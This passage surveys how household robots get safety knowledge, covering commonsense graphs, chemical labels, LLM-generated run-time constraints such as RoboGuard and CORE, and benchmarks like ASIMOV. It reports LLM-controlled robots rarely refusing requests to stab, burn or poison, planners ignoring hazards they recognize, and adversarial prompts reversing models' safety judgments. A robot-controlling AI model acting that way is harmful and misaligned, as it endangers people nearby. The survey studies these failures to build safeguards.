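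ConceptNet, a free graph of general knowledge, seems to have thin coverage of danger. In a browser for commonsense statements run by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the property "be dangerous to child" has only two subjects, an axe and cleaning supplies under the sink, both from ConceptNet. The browser may not include all of ConceptNet, and other dangers may be worded differently. For "sharp object", for example, the browser lists "be dangerous", "be dangerous to live thing" and the misspelt "be dangerouse" as separate entries. The entry about cleaning supplies is also too specific, because read literally it stops applying when the robot takes the bleach out from under the sink.

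Programs can also build such graphs from ordinary text. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *What is Ascent++?* page describes one with two million statements about 10,000 popular concepts, all taken from web pages. Large graphs can still lack useful facts. Pomarlan and Porzel started from a merged graph with millions of triples and found plenty of trivia but nothing about which tools are used for wiping. They also found errors, such as a statement that amputating is a way of audiotaping, and corrected many triples by hand.

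Robots already use such sources for safety work. The Knowledge Media Institute's *Meet HanS* page describes a robot that patrols an office at the Open University and looks for missing fire extinguishers and blocked exits. A program assembled the robot's knowledge of objects from several large collections. Unlike most homes, though, an office has written health and safety rules that the robot can check for compliance.

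### Labels, poison information and recalls

Chemical labels are better evidence than commonsense graphs because the manufacturer is legally responsible for them. The Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme, defines the red-bordered diamonds on cleaning products and gives each warning a code. H314 means that a product causes severe skin burns and eye damage, and P102 is the instruction to keep it out of reach of children. A bottle with both codes supplies steps 3 and 4 of the inference almost directly. Chang, Lovette and colleagues (2025), at the drug company Merck, built an ontology-based system for the safety data sheets that accompany chemicals. The Globally Harmonized System covers only chemicals, so a robot could not use its codes to recognize the danger of a hot kettle or a whole grape.

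Poison information is harder for a robot to use. In the European Union, labels on many hazardous mixtures carry a code that lets a poison centre identify the exact formula. A robot could read the code to the centre in an emergency, but it could not look up the ingredients itself because the formulas are confidential.

Product recalls don't fit an ontology's class structure very well. A recall usually covers particular models or batches, so a robot can't infer that a kettle has a faulty handle from the fact that it is a kettle. It would have to read the model number on the base and compare it with a current list. This is practical if the number is legible, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes recalls in a form that programs can search.

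Kümpel, de Groot and colleagues (2020), in *Using Linked Data to Help Robots Understand Product-related Actions*, connected a robot's barcode scans to outside knowledge. They entered 186 household products from their laboratory, sorted them into 103 classes taken from drugstore websites, and linked the classes to ConceptNet and Wikidata. The robot could then look up that laundry detergent is used for laundry. A later resource, ProductKG, links ingredients to allergens, which a robot needs to apply a rule against serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. ProductKG identifies ingredients by matching text, so it could miss one listed under an unusual name on the packet.

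No one seems to have fully audited the hazard facts in any of these resources. Kümpel and colleagues left the completeness and accuracy of their graph for later work. An audit could use competency questions, which are questions an ontology must be able to answer. *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases* (2025) uses them to check knowledge about household scenes. For hazards, an auditor could ask which objects in a kitchen are corrosive and compare the answers with a list made by people.

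### Finding the gaps in an ontology

Harper and Caleb-Solly wanted to use an ontology to give the guide words of Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis a formal basis. They planned three layers. The foundational layer would define the most abstract categories, the domain layer would add concepts from a field such as system safety, and the application layer would cover what a particular kind of machine, such as an assistive robot, encounters.

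The researchers reviewed four candidates for the foundation and chose the Unified Foundational Ontology, which divides individual things into those that persist, such as a kettle, and those that unfold over time, such as a spill. They found this division logically incomplete and proposed two more types to complete it. They also wanted to include boundaries that exist only by convention, such as a doorway between two rooms, because these can affect how people and robots behave.

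Harper and Caleb-Solly expected to complete the foundational layer, but judged informally that gaps would appear from the domain layer onwards, because real things combine in too many ways to list. They still thought it useful to know where the gaps are. If a household ontology has a category for liquids in unlabelled containers with no hazards listed under it, an analyst can see the gap and do something about it. An analyst could still miss the hamster in its plastic ball, because a category that already lists dogs and cats doesn't look empty.

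### When a fact is absent

A robot also needs a way to handle facts missing from its knowledge base while it is working. Planning software usually makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any missing statement as false. If nobody has recorded that a new drain cleaner is dangerous, the robot treats it as harmless and may put it in the toy box.

Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown. The Web Ontology Language, which KnowRob uses, follows this convention. The robot then has no grounds for calling the drain cleaner dangerous or harmless, so its designers must decide what it does with unknown objects. Two versions of the same rule show what is at stake:

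G(PutsWithinReach → ¬ListedAsDangerous)

G(PutsWithinReach → ListedAsHarmless)

A robot could be forbidden to leave objects listed as hazardous within a toddler's reach, or it could be allowed to leave only objects listed as safe there. These two rules are equivalent if every object is on exactly one of the two lists. If an object is on neither list, the first rule lets the robot leave it within reach and the second forbids this. The second rule is safer, but it could make the robot almost useless, because people rarely record that a wooden spoon or a cushion is harmless.

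A robot's caution about an unknown object should depend on what it is about to do with it. It can be strict about anything it leaves near a child or adds to food, because putting an unknown bottle on a high shelf instead barely inconveniences the family. It can be less strict about moving an unfamiliar ornament from one high shelf to another. It could also ask someone or look the object up. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check a command for four categories of hazard at three levels (the task, the surroundings and the user). The system then passes the hazards and a list of unknowns to the next stage.

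Some software generates negative statements from missing facts. UnCommonSense, a project of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, lists the statement that vinegar cannot provide a cleansing effect. It infers this because it has statements about cleansing for olive oil and salt, which it classes as similar to vinegar, but none for vinegar itself. The statement's confidence score is only 0.07, but a robot that ignored the score would have no basis for inferring that someone had filled the kettle with vinegar to clean it.

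### Facts that hold only in context

The triple "knife – is – dangerous" applies equally to a knife on a chopping board and a knife in a cot, though only the second is an emergency. A robot that removed every dangerous object would take the knife away while a parent was cutting carrots.

One approach is to record dangerous combinations of objects and places. For *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of whether AI models notice hazards in simulated homes, annotators marked places in 12 rooms where the wrong object could cause a fire, an electric shock, a fall, a trip or harm to a child. Two annotators separately judged which objects were flammable, electrical or unsafe for children, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 367 objects with safety attributes. If a cot is marked as a child-safety place and a knife as unsafe for children, a knife in the cot counts as a hazard, but a knife on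 a cutting board does not.

Dangerous pairs of objects are harder to list. *Chemical safety in the home*, official advice from Northern Ireland's nidirect, warns against mixing household cleaners because some combinations, such as chlorine bleach and ammonia, can form a highly toxic gas. Neither bottle's entry in a knowledge base would show this hazard unless somebody had recorded the pair. A set of 367 objects has 67,161 possible pairs, too many for people to check by hand.

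Exceptions are also hard to handle, because in the logic that Pomarlan and Porzel used, adding a fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. If knives must stay out of children's reach, the robot can't make an exception for a blunt table knife beside a ten-year-old's plate unless somebody rewrites the rule. Pomarlan and Porzel planned to add default rules with open-ended lists of exceptions.

A fuller record would help with all of these cases. Gao and colleagues describe a hazard record that specifies who or what could be harmed, the conditions that trigger the harm, the signals a sensor could observe, and the severity. ConceptNet's statement that an axe is dangerous to a child gives only the source of the danger and who could be harmed.

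### Matching an object to the wrong concept

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *bleach* page correctly lists bleach as toxic, but its broader categories include "anime" (*Bleach* is also a Japanese animated series) alongside "chemical" and "disinfectant". The link to "anime" has a weight of 0.59, slightly more than the link to "solution". A graph of weighted links has no check for this kind of error, whereas a strict ontology could declare that nothing is both a chemical and a television programme, and the reasoning software would then report the contradiction.

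Broad classes can cause a subtler error. In their published example, Kümpel and colleagues declare the whole class of cleaning products to be the same as "detergent". This works for looking up what a product is for, but if someone added an oven cleaner to the class, a robot looking up the cleaner's hazards would get those of detergent.

A barcode can also mislead a robot when someone has refilled the package with something else. In *Safety Tips for Storing Household Chemicals*, Singapore's Consumer Product Safety Office advises people not to move chemicals into other containers, since someone may use or drink them by mistake. If a grandparent keeps bleach in an old lemonade bottle, the robot will classify the contents as a soft drink from the barcode. Every later step in its inference is valid, but it might pour a toddler a glass of bleach. An unlabelled bottle would be safer, because the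 robot would at least treat the contents as unknown.

### Asking a language model instead

A language model can answer many of the same questions without a graph and is much less sensitive to spelling and wording. In *ConceptBot*, Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025) tested what a graph adds. Their system detects the objects in a scene and fetches up to 100 ConceptNet statements about each. It keeps those close in meaning to properties such as "fragile", "dangerous" and "poisonous" and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then assigns properties to the objects. For riskier jobs, it also scores each object's danger from 1 to 5, alone and in combination with other objects. A plastic cup, for example, scores 1 alone and 3 with a microwave. If ConceptNet has too little on an object, the system searches Wikipedia.

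The researchers ran the system with and without the ConceptNet statements, using GPT-4o mini.

| Type of task | Correct plans with ConceptNet | Correct plans without it |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an implied request | 87% | 64% |
| Avoiding a risk | 76% | 58% |
| Sorting objects by material | 70% | 51% |
| Separating toxic things from safe ones | 86% | 56% |

These gains are large, but the test favoured the graph. For the tasks on materials and toxicity, the researchers chose objects that ConceptNet contains. For the laboratory trials, they trained the object detector on the objects it would see, which made the robot less likely to match an object to the wrong concept. Only eight tasks tested risk avoidance, with ten attempts at each. GPT-4o mini was small and cheap, and a current model would probably identify jack beans as toxic without the graph. The researchers tried two other models,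 but only with the graph, so the results don't show how much a stronger model would gain from it.

The filter that selects statements is also sensitive to its threshold. It kept statements with a similarity score above 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 would have removed the statement that jack beans are toxic, which scored 0.79, while a threshold of 0.7 would have let in a link between apples and Adam and Eve.

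Correct facts didn't always affect the plan. The system recognized that transfer paper also contains plastic and wax, but still put it in a paper-only bin because the model prioritized the request. Leanza and colleagues list this and ConceptNet's gaps in specialized subjects as the system's two main limitations. For a safety rule, the remedy is to give the fact to a shield as well as to the model.

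Language models can also help build the knowledge base. The agent in *SafeMind* uses a store of general safety rules that a language model abstracted from descriptions of risky tasks. The paper's tests suggest that a varied set of rules transfers better to new tasks than a narrow one, so adding a hundred more rules about fire may help less than adding a few about the order of steps. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), a model that interprets camera images must report hazards through fixed functions, such as "avoid above" applied to a cup and a laptop. A program could store such a report as a fact for people to review.

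### Why keep an explicit base

The best argument for an explicit knowledge base is that people can find and correct its mistakes. Suppose the robot leaves oven cleaner on the coffee table. If it used an ontology, an engineer can go through the five steps and find that the product was classed as detergent. Moving it to "corrosive cleaner" corrects the result of every rule that depends on its class, for every robot that uses the base. Before releasing the change, the engineer can also have the software list all the conclusions it affects.

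If the robot had asked a language model, the engineer could read the model's explanation, but it might not describe what produced the answer. Adding a sentence about oven cleaner to the prompt would probably help with oven cleaner, but nobody could be sure that it would also help with descaler or leave the robot's behaviour with washing-up liquid unchanged.

Somebody has to keep deciding which rules in an explicit knowledge base apply to the present task and how to add new ones, which *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) identifies as a key challenge. An engineer who traces a rule to the code on a chemical label has good reason to trust it, but if the source is an old ConceptNet entry, the engineer still has to find out whether the rule is true.

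## Constraints proposed by language models for the scene at hand

A language model can propose safety rules at run time for the scene the robot finds, such as a kitchen where a kettle is heating and a dog is asleep in front of the sink. A knowledge base may record that kettles get hot, but it has no entry for that dog. When engineers use a model to analyze hazards at design time, they can review its answers before anyone relies on them, but at run time the robot may have to act on an answer that no person has seen.

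### From a scene to a constraint

The robot sends a language model either a list of objects and their positions or a camera image, with a prompt asking what could go wrong. The model or another program turns the answer into formulas or spatial limits, such as a zone around a toddler that a kettle may not enter. Software then checks these constraints, and a shield or motion controller enforces them.

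Here is an invented example. The stove is on and the robot is about to lift the kettle. Its scene description lists a full kettle, a lit burner, a tea towel on the oven door, a child on the floor three metres away, a dog in front of the sink and a cloth beside the tap. The model returns five hazards:

| Hazard in the model's answer | Proposed constraint | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The child could be scalded | Keep the hot kettle at least 1.5 metres from the child | Accepted |
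| The robot could trip over the dog | Keep the robot's feet at least half a metre from the dog | Accepted |
| The tea towel could catch fire | G(StoveOn → ¬NextTo(TeaTowel, Stove)) | Already broken, so the robot must turn off the burner or move the towel |
| The kettle's lid could fall off | G(CarryingHotKettle → LidClosed) | The robot has no value for LidClosed, so it must look or ask |
| The smoke alarm may have a flat battery | G(StoveOn → SmokeAlarmWorks) | Rejected, because the scene description contains no smoke alarm |

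The software can check that a formula is grammatical, that its objects exist and that the robot can still make tea without breaking any rule. None of these checks shows that the list of hazards is complete. Here the model missed the dirty cloth. The description mentions the cloth but not that it was used to wipe up raw chicken that morning, so the model had little reason to list it as a hazard.

A shield can enforce the formulas. For the spatial limits, a controller can use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. Let *h* be the distance in metres from the kettle to the edge of the child's zone. A simple version of the condition is:

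dh/dt ≥ −h

The kettle may therefore approach the edge at no more than *h* metres per second. The limit is 0.5 metres per second at half a metre away, 0.1 at 10 centimetres, and zero at the edge. The controller chooses the permitted movement that differs least from the planned one. This works well if the zone is in the right place and the child doesn't run at the robot faster than it can back away.

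### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, starts from a few general rules that people write in advance, such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits". It also needs a description of what the robot can do. While the robot is running, a language model receives a map of the surroundings as structured text. The map lists objects and regions with their coordinates, which regions connect, and which objects the robot can get to from each region. The model reasons through the general rules and writes temporal-logic constraints for that map. If the map includes a back door, for instance, "don't block exits" might become:

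G(¬StopsAtBackDoor)

A second component translates the robot's proposed plan into temporal logic as well. It then looks for a plan that satisfies the safety constraints and otherwise follows the user's wishes as closely as possible.

The language model writes the constraints without using the user's request, so a badly worded or malicious request can't easily weaken them. But the model also can't adapt a rule when the request includes a good reason to, such as a cut finger that justifies opening the medicine cabinet.

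In tests in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without impairing safe plans. These tests concentrated on people deliberately trying to make the robot cause harm. The danger there is usually in the request itself, and a general rule against harming people applies fairly obviously. But the parent who asks for tea mentions nothing dangerous, so RoboGuard would have to infer the hazards from a map of names and positions, which doesn't show whether a kettle is hot or a cloth is dirty unless somebody adds those facts.

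### The semantic safety filter

Brunke and colleagues built a filter that adjusts a robot arm's limits to what the arm is holding. According to Tsai and colleagues, it restricted a real arm differently when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. This makes sense because a robot can carry a dry sponge upside down over a laptop without doing damage. In a kitchen, the filter also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

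A library of expert rules can do the same if someone has tagged water as a liquid and the laptop as electronic. The filter uses a language model to identify these properties, so it could in principle handle a vase or a bowl of soup that no expert had listed. But the right restriction depends on what the container holds. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty, and if the model receives only the word "mug", its restriction is a guess.

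*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* criticizes this approach because it provides no way to edit the constraints while the robot is running. That would be a problem if the robot emptied the cup halfway through a job, or if someone put a laptop down beside it. Tsai and colleagues give examples of actions the filter blocked but don't report how often it missed dangerous ones, so they show that the idea works on a real arm but not how reliable it is.

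### CORE

RoboGuard needs a map and general rules written by people. CORE, from the same group at the University of Pennsylvania, needs only a depth camera and a broad instruction to behave safely. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues designed it for robots moving through places they have never seen (*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, 2026).

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks for things that matter to safety, such as a wet-floor sign. It pairs each with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around or between. "On the floor" might describe a safe region, and "around the wet-floor sign" an unsafe one. The model also writes a justification. Another model finds the floor and the sign in the image, and the software marks their pixels, widening the area for "around" and filling the gap between objects for "between". The permitted region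 is the safe areas minus the unsafe ones.

The software uses the depth measurements to transfer these pixels to a grid on the ground. For each square of the grid, it counts how many observed points fell in safe and unsafe areas:

probability that the square is safe = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

The robot may enter squares whose probability of being safe is above a threshold. A square with 80 safe points and 20 unsafe ones has a probability of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 would let the robot in and one of 0.9 would keep it out. Counting this way prevents one strange answer from changing the whole route, but it can also override a correct warning that the model gives only occasionally. Unless old counts expire, a square where the toddler has just sat down may keep a high probability for some time.

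A control barrier function then keeps the robot inside the permitted region. The method assumes the robot recognizes a dangerous area before entering it. If the model detects a wet floor only when the robot is standing on it, the guarantee no longer applies.

In experiments, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that couldn't reason about context, and performed about as well as a system that was given the correct context. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are too few to estimate rare failures, but they suggest that better motion control would add little until the rules improve.

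CORE's constraints also cover only where the robot may go. Its four terms can express "around the dog" but not "don't reuse the cloth until someone has washed it", however accurate the model is about hygiene.

### What models know about physical danger

All three systems rely on a model's knowledge of how people get hurt. The best-known test of this knowledge is ASIMOV-2.0. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it on the leading models of September 2025. Its scenarios are based on hospital injury reports and limits from industrial robot standards. A typical item describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options and rate its severity. It also has to judge whether an action, such as telling the grandmother, would eliminate the risk, reduce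 it, increase it or make no difference.

Human raters supplied the reference answers to 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos. For 164 generated images, the models had to point to objects a robot could handle within a stated limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury from a written scenario | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% |
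| Recognizing whether the injury would be severe | The same models averaged 88.7% |
| Judging the effect of an action | The best score was 74% |
| Judging how severe the injury would be after the action | The best score was 66% |
| Pointing only to objects within the robot's limits | Models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The first result is impressive, but choosing from four injuries is easier than noticing the danger unprompted, as a robot must do at run time. The researchers also removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed, and such scenarios are common in real kitchens. The third result matters more for a shield, which has to determine whether a proposed action will make things better or worse.

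Accuracy also fell when the models had to recognize the danger in a video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. It fell less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robot that relies on written descriptions avoids some of this loss, but moves the problem to the program that writes them.

The models made fewer mistakes on the image test when they could reason more before answering. Jindal and colleagues improved the results further by training models on examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits. Reasoning takes time, however, and the smaller, faster models that a robot could run on board generally scored lower.

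### What changed in 2026

These scores are now more than a year old, and newer models do much better on at least some related tests. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and monitors its progress, on 30 July 2026. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a customer-support software company, collected the figures from Google's charts:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within one metre |
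|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The first column measures how well models keep to physical constraints while reasoning about a task, so it resembles the image test in ASIMOV-2.0. The tests may differ in difficulty, but an error rate of about 2% instead of nearly 40% suggests a real improvement. A product's name is not a reliable guide to this ability, since ER 1.6 was also a robotics model and came out only in April.

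*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model can halt a humanoid when a person is nearby and let it continue once the area is clear. But 93% accuracy still means 7 mistakes in 100 test cases. Utomo notes that the streaming version of the model accepts only one camera frame per second, so a toddler running at two metres per second covers two metres between frames. A simple distance sensor would be a better choice for the emergency stop.

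Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with this release. It tests how well the planning model supervises the model that moves the robot. Parada lists three of the abilities it measures: refusing unsafe commands, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is particularly useful for run-time rules, because a robot that can't tell whether a kettle's lid is closed should ask before lifting the kettle. It helps less with omissions, because nothing prompts a model to ask about a lid it has overlooked.

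Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to the Gemini Robotics 2 safety technical report for them. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that the benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including use in settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this wording covers the tea kitchen. In November, Parada announced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that she says improves dexterity, reliability and safety.

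### Knowing about a danger without acting on it

A model may recognize a hazard and still produce a plan that ignores it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that many household agents often did this when tested on AgentSafe, a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately.

More recent models have the same weakness. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September test called RoboHarm, in which researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a third model control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly requested five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials they recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. Some of the other 278 trials may have failed for lack of skill. The models very likely knew that stabbing is dangerous, even though they rarely refused.

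Written safety rules help some models more than others. *LEASH* (2026) tested current models as robot planners with and without its safeguards. In simulation, the safeguards reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.2% to zero. Gemini 4 Argon also improved, but in some runs it appeared not to follow the safety policy. GPT-6 Luna correctly steered a drink around a laptop, but elsewhere it knocked things over and collided with people, and its harm rate with the safeguards was still 12.7%.

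*LEASH* also reports trials on a real robot. Four planners (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) caused no harm in 13 runs each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a planner with a one-in-six chance of causing harm in each run would still have about a 9% chance of causing none in 13. Grok 4.7's harm rate was 38.5%, partly because of unstable motion.

These results are another reason to send the constraints to a shield as well as to the planner, although the shield can't enforce a constraint that the model never proposed.

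### Omissions, invented hazards and changing answers

A model can omit a hazard because the scene description lacks the relevant fact, as with the chicken. The robot then needs other sensors or a record of earlier events. A model can also have the relevant fact but fail to connect it to the hazard, and a better model would help mainly with this problem. If the constraint language has no way to express the hazard, as with CORE and the cloth, the robot's designers have to extend the language.

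Models can also report hazards that don't exist. Suppose one mistakes a reflection on the tiles for a puddle and bans the robot from the area around the sink. The robot can't make the family tea, and after a week of this they may turn the checks off. A false hazard can also be directly dangerous. If the model imposes the ban while the robot is holding the kettle, and every free worktop is beside the sink, the robot has nowhere to put it down.

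The answer may also change from one run to the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a slight change in the camera angle or the order of the objects can lead to a different list. The dog might appear in one answer and be missing from the next. ASIMOV-2.0's accuracy scores are averages over many scenarios, so they don't show how often a model would name the same hazards twice in one kitchen. An experimenter could measure this by submitting the same scene 50 times and counting how often each hazard appears.

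Asking a model several times and combining its answers can help, but this has a trade-off. Suppose a real hazard appears in 30% of the model's answers and an invented one in 10%, and the answers are independent. The table shows how likely each hazard is to become a rule.

| Method | Real hazard | Invented hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 30% | 10% |
| Ask five times and keep every hazard named | 83% | 41% |
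| Ask five times and keep hazards named at least three times | 16% | 1% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the invented hazards, but it is more likely than asking once to drop the real one. Keeping every proposed hazard and asking a parent about the doubtful ones seems better when someone could be scalded, though the vote may be good enough when the risk is a scratch on the worktop.

The robot also needs a way to handle a rule that is missing from the language model's next answer. Tsai and colleagues argue that when the evidence for lifting a restriction is missing or out of date, the restriction should stay in place while the robot checks again or asks. The robot should therefore keep avoiding the dog until it has seen the dog leave. Otherwise, a random change in the model's wording could lead the robot to carry a full kettle over the dog.

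### Why a second model may miss the same hazard

The table optimistically assumes that the answers are independent. A hazard that is hard to detect in one camera image is probably hard to detect in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this in CORE's guarantee, which limits the probability of leaving the safe region to a chosen value, δ. They set aside part of that risk, γ, for situations in which the model can't make safe detections. The guarantee therefore holds on average over many places and situations. If a particular kitchen is one of the situations covered by γ, the robot can miss the hazard no matter how many images it takes.

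Checking the first model's answer with a different model has a similar limitation. Suppose each model misses 10 hazards in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 hazard will be missed by both. But if neither model can recognize 5 of the hazards, perhaps because both learned from similar text, and each misses another 5 at random, about 5.3 will be missed by both. Adding the second model then reduces omissions by about half, not by the nine-tenths that a designer who assumed independence would expect.

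Jindal and colleagues give an example of a shared mistake. They told the models that a robot had a simple clamp and couldn't lift an object if off-centre weight would make it twist out of the clamp. When asked where to grip an object, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places. One example doesn't show how common shared mistakes are, and newer models may get it right. To find out, researchers would need to publish which items each model fails, because average scores don't show whether two models fail the same ones.

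Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. It combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, which is sensible because a force limit can work even when a language model has misunderstood the scene. Two language models that read the same description are much more likely to miss the same hazards. Neither can tell from "cloth, beside the tap" that the cloth has touched raw chicken, but both could if they also had a record of what the robot saw that morning.

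## Rule sets generated from images and injury records

Engineers can also have language models write rules before a robot enters any home, when there is time to compare thousands of proposals and test the results against people's opinions. The best-known attempt is the ASIMOV project, in which Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark and a framework for generating robot constitutions. Models wrote the project's rules, starting from pictures of real places, unlike the AutoRT constitution, which researchers wrote by adapting Asimov's laws by hand.

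### From a photograph to a constitution

The process begins with a photograph of an ordinary scene. Most such scenes are fairly safe, so a model edits the picture to add a danger. In an invented example, the photograph shows a kitchen table with a cloth on it, and the edited version adds a toddler holding the hem of the cloth.

Next, a model writes contexts, which are background facts that the picture may not show, along with good and bad instructions for the robot. If someone has just made coffee, "put the mug on the table" is a bad instruction and "put the mug at the back of the worktop" is a good one. If the coffee has been standing since last night, the first instruction is harmless. One picture can therefore produce several cases.

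For each bad outcome, a model writes a rule that would have prevented it, such as "Do not put a hot drink on a tablecloth that a small child can pull." Thousands of pictures produce many rules that are nearly the same, so a model merges the lists and removes duplicates. Merging can lose detail. For example, combining the tablecloth rule with one about table edges might produce "Keep hot drinks away from small children", which is shorter but omits the fact that a child can reach a mug by pulling on something else.

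Finally, a model amends each rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, then rewriting the rule to handle that case. The table continues the invented example.

| Invented case | Rule after the amendment |
|---|---|
| (Starting rule) | Do not put a hot drink where a child can reach it |
| A girl of 14 has asked for tea at her desk | Do not put a hot drink where a young child can reach it |
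| The mug is out of reach, but the tablecloth under it isn't | Do not put a hot drink where a young child can reach it or pull it down |
| A father with a toddler on his lap asks for his tea | The same, unless an adult is there to take the drink |

The first two amendments are improvements, but the third is a mistake because a toddler on someone's lap can easily knock over a hot mug. A later pass might correct it, but only if the model happens to generate an example of that accident.

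The finished constitution is ordinary text. A program can't check it as it checks a formula, so a language model reads the constitution and judges whether an instruction violates it. An engineer who wanted a shield to enforce the second amendment would still have to translate it:

G(PutsDownHotDrink → ¬(YoungChildCanReachIt ∨ YoungChildCanPullItDown))

Starting from photographs can turn up household dangers that a model might not include if asked for a list, because real rooms contain odd combinations of objects. The added danger still has to be one that a model can come up with and draw. A toddler pulling on a tablecloth is easy to draw, but the dirty cloth and the kettle full of vinegar would look normal in a picture, so this method will probably produce more rules about visible dangers than about hidden ones.

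### Hospital injury records

Part of the ASIMOV benchmark comes from reports of real injuries in the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs to find out which products are involved in injuries. About 100 hospitals, chosen as a statistical sample, take part. For each relevant emergency department visit, staff record the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the injured part of the body, the product, the place and what happened to the patient afterwards. They also write a sentence or two about the accident. Each case has a statistical weight, so a case with a weight of 80 stands for about 80 similar visits across the country.

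Sermanet and colleagues used generative models to turn such reports into test situations for the benchmark. The constitutions whose results they reported came only from the image-based part, so the value of injury records as a source of rules is still largely untested.

A model could turn injury records into rules. For example, if a record describes a 19-month-old girl who pulled a mug of tea off a worktop and scalded her chest, the model could write a rule against leaving hot drinks near the edge of a worktop when a toddler is nearby. The records' weights would also help engineers decide which rules to write first. If mugs scald ten times as many toddlers as kettles do, the rule about mugs should come before one about kettles.

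However, the record leaves a lot for the engineer to decide. It probably doesn't mention how far the mug was from the edge, how hot the tea was or who put it there. NEISS also records that a product was involved in an injury, which doesn't establish that the product caused it. If a man falls downstairs while carrying a laundry basket, the record may list the stairs and the basket, and a model could write a rule about either. If he fell because he stepped on a toy, the rule needed might be to keep the stairs clear, but the record would support that rule only if someone had mentioned the toy.

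*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives some idea of how many injury records are usable. The researchers built a test for robot planners from NEISS, a database of social norms and three collections of household tasks. They converted the items to a common format that describes the danger formally, which is close to a rule. They rejected 44.9% of the items from NEISS, compared with 43.8% from ALFRED and 44.2% from BDDL, two of the household collections, which already consisted of robot tasks. They also rejected 47.2% of the social norms and 29.7% of the items from VirtualHome, the third household collection. Injury records were therefore about as hard to convert as most of the other material.

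At least one person then reviewed each of the 18,219 tasks that had passed the automated stages. Reviewers checked whether the description of the danger and the reference plans were complete and sensible, and whether the setting was practical for a robot. Someone compiling a constitution from injury records could use the same check. Reviewers would catch a nonsensical rule, such as an instruction for a wheeled robot to hold the banister, but they would be less likely to notice a missing exception in a sensible rule, particularly if only one person read it.

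### What the headline score measures

The benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. That is too many for people to label, so models are compared with human opinion on much smaller sets that people labelled. Sermanet and colleagues call the share of a model's answers that match the human labels its alignment rate. This rate was 84.3% with their best constitution and 58.6% without one.

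Both figures are averages over two kinds of test. In normal mode, the researchers simply asked for a judgement. In adversarial mode, the prompt tried to push the model towards a wrong answer. They give 87.7% and 83.6% for normal mode. If the averages weight the two modes equally, the remaining scores follow by subtraction:

| | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
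| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the adversarial tests. A score of 33.6% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the hostile prompt must often have reversed the model's answer. Given a constitution, the model was much harder to mislead, which is useful for a robot that strangers may talk to. But the parent who asks for tea isn't trying to trick the robot, so the relevant gain for that request is the 4.1 points in normal mode, where the constitution removed about a quarter of the model's errors.

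Even this smaller gain is uncertain. A model without a constitution can't judge whether an instruction violates one, so the researchers asked it a different question, and some of the gain may come from that change in wording rather than from the rules. The natural control would be to give the model a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as rules about chess, and ask whether the instruction violates it.

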